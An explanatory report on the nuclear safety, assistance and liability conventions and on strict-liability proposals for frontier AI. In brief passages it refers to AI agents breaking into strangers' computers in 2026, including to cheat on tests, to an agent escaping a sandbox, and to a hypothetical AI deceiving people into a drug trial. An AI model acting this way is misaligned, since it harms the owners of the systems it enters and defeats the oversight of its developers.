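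## What do the nuclear safety conventions require, and have they worked?

The three nuclear safety conventions cover accident reports, emergency help and the regulation of power plants. None provides for penalties or for safety inspections by outsiders. Some governments say the conventions have strengthened national regulators. But Japan took part in every review before the Fukushima accident of 2011, and governments have mostly been free to leave costly safety problems unsolved.

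### Two treaties within five months of Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff at first suspected that their own plant was leaking. Swedish scientists traced the radioactive material to the Soviet Union from its composition and the wind direction. Moscow admitted the accident that evening in a statement of a few sentences. For nearly three days, other governments could not tell people to keep children indoors or cows off the grass.

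The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but governments were not ready to accept binding rules (Washington 1997, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*). In May 1986 the IAEA's board called for treaties on both subjects. Governments adopted them on 26 September, and 51 countries signed within hours. The earlier guidelines probably explain some of this speed, since they gave the negotiators a starting point.

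The treaty on reporting nuclear accidents took effect a month after it was adopted because it needed the consent of only three states, compared with fifty for the Cartagena Protocol.

### What a government must report

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident involving a listed facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The list includes any reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and shipments of nuclear fuel. It doesn't include nuclear weapons, but governments may report accidents with them voluntarily.

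The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows that could help them limit the harm:

- the likely cause of the accident and how it may develop;
- the amount and type of material released, and the height it reached;
- weather conditions and forecasts, which other countries need to predict where the material will go;
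- radiation measurements, and any steps to protect people nearby.

It must update this information as the emergency develops. Every party also names an office to send and receive warnings, and someone there must be reachable at all times.

The convention's weak point is that it does not define "radiological safety significance" by a dose, a quantity or anything else an outsider could measure. The government responsible for the accident therefore makes the first judgement, when it knows little and may be embarrassed. It might honestly decide that a small leak would hurt nobody abroad, even though a neighbouring country would have wanted to test its milk for contamination. It also has no duty to report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, even if a neighbouring country runs reactors of the same design.

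A government in doubt should report, because the duty to report covers releases that "may" cross a border and "could" matter. The Chernobyl release would easily have qualified. A state that thinks its neighbour broke the rule can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state has opted out.

The detectability of radiation helps more than the conventions' wording because, as Forsmark showed, foreign detectors can reveal a large release whether or not the responsible government admits it. Nothing comparable revealed Anthropic's break-ins of 2026.

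### Asking for help

Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, a party can ask any other party or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. For example, Austria, which has no nuclear power plants, could ask for help measuring fallout from a foreign accident if it had too few people to do so. Each government it asked would have to reply quickly, saying whether it could help and on what terms, but could decline.

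Austria would direct the work on its own territory. The helpers could ask Austria to pay their costs, but would first have to consider the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities. Unless the governments agreed otherwise, Austria could sue the helpers for damage only in cases of wilful misconduct, and it would have to handle other people's claims against them. It would also give foreign staff immunity from arrest for acts in the course of their duties. A state can opt out of these protections when it joins the convention. The protections are sensible because experts would arrive later if they had to get legal advice first. Separate treaties determine who compensates the victims of the accident itself.

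### Duties through the life of a power plant

Reporting and assistance begin after an accident, and governments found it harder to agree on how to prevent one. From 1960 the IAEA could arrange to send safety inspectors to projects it assisted, but according to Washington it never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its rules with "missions". It was much firmer about weapons inspections, which governments had long accepted as an international concern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews several proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Such an agency could have strong inspection powers or mainly give advice, depending on which of the IAEA's roles it copied.

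Washington explains why governments resisted common safety rules. Some feared that an international standard would be set low enough for everyone to accept and would undermine stricter national standards. Reactor designs differed, so a rule written for one might not suit another. The Soviet Union cared more about its energy shortage than about the chance of an accident.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), in force since 1996, gets around these objections by setting principles and leaving the detailed standards to each country. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. For a new plant, its main requirements work as follows:

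1. **Regulator:** The government sets up a licensing system and a regulator with enough authority, staff and money. It must effectively separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power.
2. **Site:** Someone evaluates the hazards of the location. The government consults neighbouring countries that the plant is likely to affect, but they have no veto.
3. **Safety assessment:** Before construction and again before start-up, there must be a thorough assessment, which the regulator oversees. The design needs several layers of protection, so that one failure does not release radiation.
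4. **Operation:** The licence holder has the prime responsibility for safety. It must report significant incidents to the regulator.
5. **Later life:** The safety assessment continues as long as the plant does, and takes account of operating experience and new information.

The fourth rule matters because the operator is always at the plant, while a regulator only visits. It also stops an operator from arguing that a licence shifted the responsibility to the government.

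A country that joins the convention must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to its existing plants. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of energy needs and economic effects. A government that needs the electricity can therefore keep an unsafe plant open for years without clearly breaking the convention. Most of the other duties require only "appropriate steps", which makes a breach hard to prove.

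### How governments review one another

Every three years, each party reports on how it has carried out its duties, and the other parties question it. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) sets out the timetable for the latest review.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Deadline for national reports |
| 15 December 2025 | Deadline for written questions about other countries' reports |
| 16 March 2026 | Deadline for answers |
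| 13–24 April 2026 | Meeting in Vienna, where seven groups of countries discuss the reports |

*10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (ASNR, 2026) describes the French nuclear regulator's part in the meeting. The regulator's staff wrote questions and comments for more than 80 countries, and France received more than 240 questions. France's review group commended its plan for recruiting and training nuclear workers and named nine other areas of good performance. The group also identified two key issues, including the regulator's position on running reactors for more than 60 years.

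The debates are confidential. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) explains that confidentiality is meant to encourage frank discussion. The agency publishes each national report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects.

The treaty's preamble describes it as an "incentive Convention". The IAEA says it relies on self-assessment, shared information and peer review, and that neither the agency nor the other parties police compliance. The incentives are the approval of other experts, useful advice and the wish to avoid embarrassment. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they wanted as many countries as possible to join, above all those with potentially unsafe reactors in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union (*Nuclear Safety*, 2010). Penalties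 might have kept those countries out.

If a state performs badly, its group can record a "challenge" or a "suggestion", and the state should report on its progress at the next meeting. The group decides its findings by consensus, which discourages harsh wording. Under the convention, nobody can fine the state, inspect its plants without an invitation or close a reactor. If two governments disagree about what the convention means, their only remedy under it is to consult each other at a meeting of the parties. Even the Cartagena Protocol goes further, since its parties can formally caution a government by name.

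### Fukushima and the regulator inside the ministry

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. More than 160,000 people had to flee nearby towns, according to The Japan Times (2015).

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety called for an effective separation of the two roles. Japan kept this arrangement even though it had belonged to the convention from the start. GAO reports that it had also hosted five IAEA missions to power plants and two to its regulator by the end of 2009. In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. Japan created an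 independent regulator that September.

The convention already required countries to keep their nuclear regulators independent, and other governments could have pressed Japan to comply at four review meetings before the Fukushima accident. GAO notes that the public summary of the 2008 meeting mentioned continuing concerns about the independence of some countries' regulators. Delegates may have had Japan in mind, but Japanese voters couldn't find out because the debates were confidential. This is the strongest evidence against relying on private criticism alone.

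As after Chernobyl, governments did more in the months after the accident than routine meetings had led them to do in years. In a 2015 conference speech included in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, said that nearly all parties with nuclear plants had reassessed how the plants would withstand extreme events, or had promised to. Some countries called these assessments stress tests.

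### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the convention. It would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same aims would "also be applied to existing plants" to identify suitable improvements. This second requirement was the more expensive one, because it is harder to add a stronger containment building to a reactor that has been running for thirty years than to include one in a new design.

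Two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Swissinfo pointed out that the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country and Russia exported the most reactors. Opponents argued that the change would stall in national parliaments, The Japan Times reported. Grossi, who chaired the talks, warned that a split would leave the world with two sets of safety rules.

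These objections were reasonable, since an amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. But it would still have bound some countries, and because the parties had decided to act only by consensus, a few opponents could block it for everyone. On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
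| Legal force | Binding on countries that ratified it | A political commitment |
| New plants | Design to avoid long-term contamination outside the site | Much the same aim |
| Existing plants | Apply the same aim to find and make suitable improvements | Assess regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
| Start | After ratification | At once |

Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, told Bloomberg in *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that without the support of the big nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved. But in ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety.

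Both verdicts are partly right. The declaration put the Swiss aim on the agenda of every later review without needing any parliament's approval. However, it only guides governments "as appropriate", and its wording on old plants added little to what the convention already required. The parties' 2026 report found that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration, but governments write those reports about themselves. The European Union wrote a similar aim into binding law in 2014. Its members already shared a legislature and a court, and could agree to more than the 77 parties in Vienna could.

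### A plant under occupation

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes the state with jurisdiction over a plant responsible for its safety, and gives the prime responsibility to the licence holder. Ukraine has jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia and the licence holder is Ukrainian, but neither controls the site.

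At the April 2026 review, one party, unnamed in the official report, said it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. Russia tried to report on Zaporizhzhia as if the plant were its own. The UK Government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this, saying that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant. The parties argued over the wording of their final report, then agreed on a version that mentions the dispute in a footnote.

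Grossi, who by then headed the IAEA, had asked delegates to keep to technical matters and raise geopolitical ones elsewhere. This kept the review going, but largely excluded the most obvious breakdown of nuclear regulation. The agency has done more by keeping staff at the plant since September 2022, under an arrangement separate from the convention's review process. Rules that depend on a responsible operator stop working when the operator loses control of a reactor or an AI system.

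### Who turned up in 2026

By April 2026 the convention had 98 parties. According to the IAEA's report on the review, 87 of them attended, 13 submitted no national report and another 11 submitted theirs late. A third of the parties asked no written questions. The report includes a complaint, also made by the presidents of earlier meetings, that many parties met their review obligations only in part.

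None of the countries that stayed away or sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so their lapses matter less than two others. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, was among those that reported late. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the written questions they received. Altogether, governments asked 5,481 questions and answered 96% of them on time.

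Iran is not a party to the convention. In 2010 it was the only country with a nuclear power programme that had not joined, and it has had a working reactor at Bushehr since 2011.

The groups gave 229 commendations, counting both "good practices" and "areas of good performance". They also recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, fewer than one suggestion per country present. Delegates noted that the groups judged by different standards, which makes it hard to compare countries or to tell whether one has improved.

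The reviews can also lapse. The convention allows at most three years between meetings, but the pandemic stopped the one due in 2020, and the parties did not meet until March 2023. They went six years without a regular review, a period that included the seizure of Zaporizhzhia. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

### Did the reviews change what governments do?

GAO's 2010 audit is the best available study. GAO surveyed 64 parties to the convention, 32 of which replied, and interviewed officials from 17 parties. Nearly all who replied found the convention useful for safety, both in their own countries and worldwide. They most often credited the requirements to have a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report.

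Chinese and Pakistani representatives told GAO that the convention had helped make their regulators more independent and effective. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and licence holders. US officials said that plant operators and regulators think harder about even routine procedures when they know that foreigners will read about them.

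This evidence is modest because half the parties did not reply, and officials who had spent months preparing reports had reason to think the work worthwhile. The audit also did not compare accident rates or safety failures before and after countries joined. The convention has no performance measures that would make such a comparison easy, and half of the parties that replied thought this lack limited the convention's usefulness. The testimony from China and Pakistan is stronger evidence because it describes a change and its cause. Both countries were building reactors, and new regulators are easier to influence than established ones.

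### The industry's own reviews

Nuclear companies also review one another. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Operators from around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Their reviewers, most of whom work at other plants, visit a site to watch and talk to its staff, whereas the convention's reviewers read a report about a whole country.

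| | Convention review | IAEA mission | WANO review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Other governments | Experts from other countries | People from other operators |
| What they study | A national report | A plant or regulator, by invitation | A plant |
| Who sees the findings | Mostly governments; many national reports are public | The host government decides | Normally the operator and WANO |

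WANO also publishes figures on 11 aspects of plant performance, including unplanned automatic shutdowns and industrial accidents, according to GAO. The convention lacks measures of this kind. The two systems overlap in places. For example, the US regulator (NRC) and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the US contribution to the latest review.

Industry review can be effective when a regulator backs it. In 1987 the US regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's top executives left in early 1988. INPO's criticism carried more weight because the regulator could keep the plant closed. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) cannot close plants,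 and many of its members work under weaker regulators. WANO's secrecy may help staff admit mistakes, but it also makes the organisation's record hard for outsiders to judge.

### Weak, or effective without penalties?

Supporters of the system argue that nuclear operators and governments hardly need the threat of penalties, because an accident anywhere hurts them all. Washington reports that after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, American companies cancelled or indefinitely postponed more than a hundred planned nuclear plants, the Netherlands dropped two planned reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland gave up nuclear power entirely. Many in the industry came to think that it would not grow again until the public trusted its regulators. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to help competitors run reactors safely. Penalties could even do harm if they led operators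 to hide their mistakes.

Critics say the treaty has no inspectors, no measures of success and no consequences for failure. Countries share an interest in avoiding accidents, but a single government or company usually pays to prevent one. Armenia reopened an old Soviet-designed plant in the 1990s because it badly needed electricity. Japan's government and industry had as much to lose from an accident as anyone, but still left the regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

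The supporters' case is strongest where a country wants to be safer but does not know how. Advice from colleagues costs little, and a visiting expert can spot problems the staff no longer notice. Advice does much less when a government knows about a danger but would rather not pay to remove it. Persuading that government takes a larger reward or a real threat. GAO found that Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed eight high-risk Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Russia, which was not applying to join, was still running 11 Chernobyl-type reactors in 2010.

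## Who pays when nobody meant any harm?

The nuclear safety conventions leave compensation to other treaties, which make a reactor's operator pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Most of these rules limit how much the operator must pay, and taxpayers cover much of the rest. The treaty on damage from modified organisms requires someone to repair the damage but leaves claims for money to national law. Lawyers and campaigners have proposed liability without fault, known as strict liability, for advanced AI too. The hardest case for these proposals is a harm too large for any company to pay for.

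### How the nuclear treaties share the cost

Two treaties supply most of the rules on nuclear liability. Western European governments drew up the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Suppose a faulty German valve causes an accident at a French reactor, which contaminates a Belgian dairy farm. All three countries belong to the Paris Convention, so the farmer's claim works as follows:

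1. The farmer must show that the accident caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless.
2. The farmer claims from the French operator and cannot sue the German manufacturer, even if the valve was defective. The operator can recover money from the manufacturer only if their contract expressly allows it.
3. French courts hear the case, and Belgium must recognise their judgment.
4. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee for its full liability, which is €700 million in France.
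5. If claims exceed that sum, the French government provides up to €500 million more. A group of countries then contributes up to €300 million under a supplementary convention signed in Brussels.

Beyond €1.5 billion, the treaties guarantee the farmer nothing.

Channelling all claims to the operator spares the farmer from finding out which of hundreds of suppliers was at fault, and insurers need to cover only one party. But it also protects careless suppliers. India's 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, which made foreign reactor makers reluctant to sell there.

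The United States belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners assume all liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owner of the damaged plant must have $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 large American reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The most that victims can receive without a decision by Congress is therefore

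$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

A reactor owner in Arizona would help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania, which gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. But no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The shared layer of coverage is also untested, since the most expensive American accident so far, at Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million.

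A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, took effect in 2015. A country can join with a national law like Price-Anderson, and the members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada. After a large accident, they would all pay into a common fund. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) puts the fund's total at the equivalent of roughly $160 million. Most of the national figures below come from the same document.

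| Country | Limit on the operator's liability | Insurance or other security required |
|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion |
| India | ₹15 billion | ₹15 billion |
| China (2011 figures) | 300 million yuan | 300 million yuan |
| United States | About $16.3 billion | $500 million per site, then contributions from all large reactors |

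China limits a nuclear operator's liability for an accident to only about $40 million, though the government would add up to 800 million yuan and could add more. Finland sets no limit for victims at home but caps the total for victims abroad at €1.2 billion, so foreigners who had no say over a reactor may receive less than the people whose government licensed it.

### What Fukushima cost

Japan already had unlimited liability and the ¥120 billion security requirement when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. In December 2023, its government estimated that compensation for the accident would reach ¥9.2 trillion, more than 75 times the required security. Including clean-up and dismantling the reactors, the estimate was ¥23.4 trillion.

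The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay such sums. The government set up a body to advance TEPCO the money and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are repaying the advances over decades, so electricity customers bear much of the cost.

Other countries' compensation arrangements would also have been too small to cover an accident like Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and calculates that liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. The €1.5 billion available in France would cover about 2% of the damage.

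Strict liability and channelling helped the victims in Japan, who did not have to prove that TEPCO was negligent or work out which supplier to sue. Most settled without going to court. Unlimited liability was less successful as a deterrent, and a company that doubts a disaster will happen may ignore it. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, but the company did not build defences against one.

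### Repairing damage from modified organisms

The governments that adopted the Cartagena Protocol in 2000 could not agree on liability and postponed the question. Many developing countries later wanted binding international rules on civil claims, like those in nuclear law, but several exporting countries did not. The compromise was the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in October 2010, which requires governments to make operators respond to damage and leaves civil claims to national law.

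Suppose modified cotton from abroad passes its new gene to wild cotton in a country that has joined. The operator must tell the national authority at once, evaluate the damage and take reasonable steps to contain it. The operator must then restore the wild population or, if that is impossible, make up for the loss with something equivalent. If the operator does nothing, the authority can do the work and bill the operator. If damage is sufficiently likely, the operator must also act before it occurs.

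A public authority is in charge because nobody owns wild cotton, so no owner can sue over its loss the way nuclear victims can sue for lost income or a contaminated house. Paying damages to a farmer would not bring back a plant species either. The approach therefore suits harm to nature. It would suit the AI incidents of 2026 less well, since identifiable companies owned the computers that the agents broke into.

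The Supplementary Protocol is vaguer than nuclear law about who must act. It places the duty on the "operator", meaning anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and national law can choose among the developer, the permit holder, the exporter, the importer and others. Governments may require operators to have insurance but do not have to. Damage counts only if it is significant and measurable, if possible against a scientific baseline. Wild cotton may have no baseline because nobody counted the plants beforehand.

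The Supplementary Protocol took effect in March 2018. It has a little over fifty parties, about a third of the Cartagena Protocol's membership, including the European Union, India, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Exporters outside the Cartagena Protocol, such as the United States, would have to join that treaty before joining this one. No government is publicly known to have used the Supplementary Protocol to order a repair. This may mean little damage has occurred, or that nobody has looked for it.

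National courts have a more substantial record. In 2006, traces of an unapproved genetically modified rice developed by Bayer turned up in the American rice supply. Foreign buyers restricted imports, and prices fell. US investigators never established how the rice had spread, but Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. Ordinary law could compensate the farmers because they had measurable losses and a rich, identifiable company to sue.

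### Reservoirs, tigers and explosives

Long before nuclear power, judges made some people pay for accidents they had taken care to avoid. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, an English mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir. The owner did not know that it stood above disused mine shafts. The water burst through them and flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

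Later cases have narrowed the reservoir rule, making it harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks out of a sandbox, despite the resemblance. The defendant's use of the land must be extraordinary, the kind of damage must be foreseeable, and something must leave the land. The rule protects property in land, so it does not cover personal injury and would be an awkward basis for a claim about stolen data. Australia's highest court abolished it as a separate rule in 1994 and relies on negligence instead.

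The law on animals deals better with escape. A dog's keeper, unlike a tiger's, is usually strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog is dangerous. Developers whose models have already broken into strangers' computers are more like the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. In England and Wales, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it over. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer responsible for an escaped copy that nobody else was running.

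In the United States, abnormally dangerous activities carry strict liability, and blasting with explosives is a standard example. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving is dangerous, but it fails the second condition because nearly everyone does it.

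### What states owe their neighbours

A government seldom has to pay when a private company accidentally causes damage in another country. The best-known exception involved a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the United States. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 on top of the $350,000 Canada had already agreed to pay. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury.

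In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice interpreted a state's duty to prevent serious harm to its neighbours more narrowly than that ruling might suggest. The court required states to exercise due diligence, not to prevent all such harm. Argentina had complained that Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on a river the countries share. The court found that Uruguay should have informed and consulted Argentina first, but it found no proof that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence in preventing pollution. Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules, but no money, and the mill that had opened stayed open.

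The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had taken the same approach in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. A state must take all appropriate measures, including requiring permission for hazardous activities, assessing their risks and warning countries they might affect. A state that does this has not broken the rule if an accident still happens. Governments will accept a duty to supervise companies more readily than a duty to guarantee that no company causes harm.

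The care required of a government rises with the danger, so one that had ignored the AI incidents of 2026 would find it harder to claim after the next one that it hadn't known the risk. However, the 2001 articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they would fit an AI system that shut down a foreign power station better than one that copied a foreign company's files.

States have accepted a stricter duty for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches one must pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed. No government brought a claim over Chernobyl, which did far more damage. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the nuclear liability conventions at the time, and several countries compensated their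 own farmers.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make AI developers strictly liable for harm, like people who blast with explosives. Weil argues that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because the developer would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk before such a disaster happens, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

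Weil's example is an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim would receive $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

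The calculation is only as accurate as the jury's estimate of the probability. The extra award would be $200 million if the jury chose 0.02% and $20 billion if it chose 2%. Weil admits that the estimate is difficult, but replies that regulators need similar estimates and must make them before any system has failed. That is a fair point about what regulators can know, but they can require a sensible safeguard without putting an exact dollar figure on a catastrophe.

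American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and rarely allow awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the limit on size comes partly from the US Constitution. Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples.

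Weil accepts that the plan works poorly if small accidents rarely come before large ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil also acknowledged that companies might work hard to eliminate small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. The incidents of 2026 weaken the first worry, since they were small, numerous and traceable.

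### A bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model law that any US state could adopt. It would declare the development of the most powerful AI models abnormally dangerous, which avoids a dispute over whether courts could do so themselves. Weil has argued that training such models is clearly not a matter of common usage, because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, expects that argument to weaken as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

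Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within a year.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If one company built a model and another retrained it, a victim could claim full damages from either, provided both met the bill's definition of a frontier developer. The two companies would then divide the cost. Businesses that only used the model would be exempt, and contracts that shifted the developer's liability to them would be void.

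The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Like nuclear law, its bill removes the need to prove negligence and channels claims, although to a chain of developers rather than a single operator. The bill sets no limit on liability but does not require insurance, so victims of a trillion-dollar accident could win in court and still receive very little.

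The Hugging Face break-in, the clearest warning so far, killed nobody and does not appear to have reached any of the bill's thresholds. The bill would therefore have imposed no strict liability for it, whereas Weil would treat such an event as the best opportunity to make a developer pay.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would cover ordinary injuries. When a claim requires a certain state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had it if a human who did the same thing would have had it. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the system met the standard of care expected of a human in the same job, according to a summary on the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The industry group TechNet (2026) objected that strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, not to a general-purpose technology.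 In March a committee recommended holding the bill for further study.

### Would strict liability make developers more careful?

Strict liability may also discourage useful activities. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a developer would pay for all the harm its models caused but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse too often. Weil would use subsidies to address the lost benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would save money by having its model refuse that question.

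Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for advice and for tools that people might misuse. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to cheat on a test, because society loses almost nothing if developers prevent that. Ramakrishnan also treats such cases differently, arguing that if a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim should be able to put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The court might even make the developer prove that it had been careful.

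That solution keeps negligence as the test, so a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not pay. The developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, contends that AI systems are opaque partly because developers choose accuracy over predictability, and that courts should therefore relax the test of foreseeability in favour of injured people.

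Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also lead developers to investigate and disclose fewer risks if their findings could help someone sue them. Under Weil's plan, a voluntary search like the one that uncovered Anthropic's break-ins might produce evidence for a multibillion-dollar claim. A legislature that adopted the plan would also need to require such searches.

### Harm that no company can pay for

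Strict liability deters companies less when the possible damage exceeds everything they own. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the careful release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. If the developer has assets of $500 billion, its expected loss is 1% of that, or $5 billion, in both cases. The expected loss to society rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, but the developer has no financial reason to choose the careful release.

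Under a negligence rule, a company that took care with a release might persuade a jury that it had behaved reasonably, and so avoid bankruptcy. The company then has a reason to take care even if it could never pay for all the harm it might cause. This is the best economic argument against relying on strict liability alone, but it depends on juries being able to recognise reasonable care when experts are still working out what that means.

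Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not get affordable cover, or raise enough money from investors instead, could not release the model, so insurers would act somewhat like a licensing authority. But an insurer also has limited funds and usually covers only a fixed amount, so it has little reason to care about damage above that amount.

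Nuclear law deals with this problem through public money and safety regulation. Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters say the Act gives victims a secure source of payment and may pay them sooner than an ordinary lawsuit would. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on whether the law's main purpose is to compensate victims or to prevent accidents.

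In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects the idea because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe at any level of ability. A limit on liability would reduce the developer's incentive to find out. This is a strong argument against a low limit, but it does not show that unlimited liability would work, since TEPCO's liability was already unlimited.

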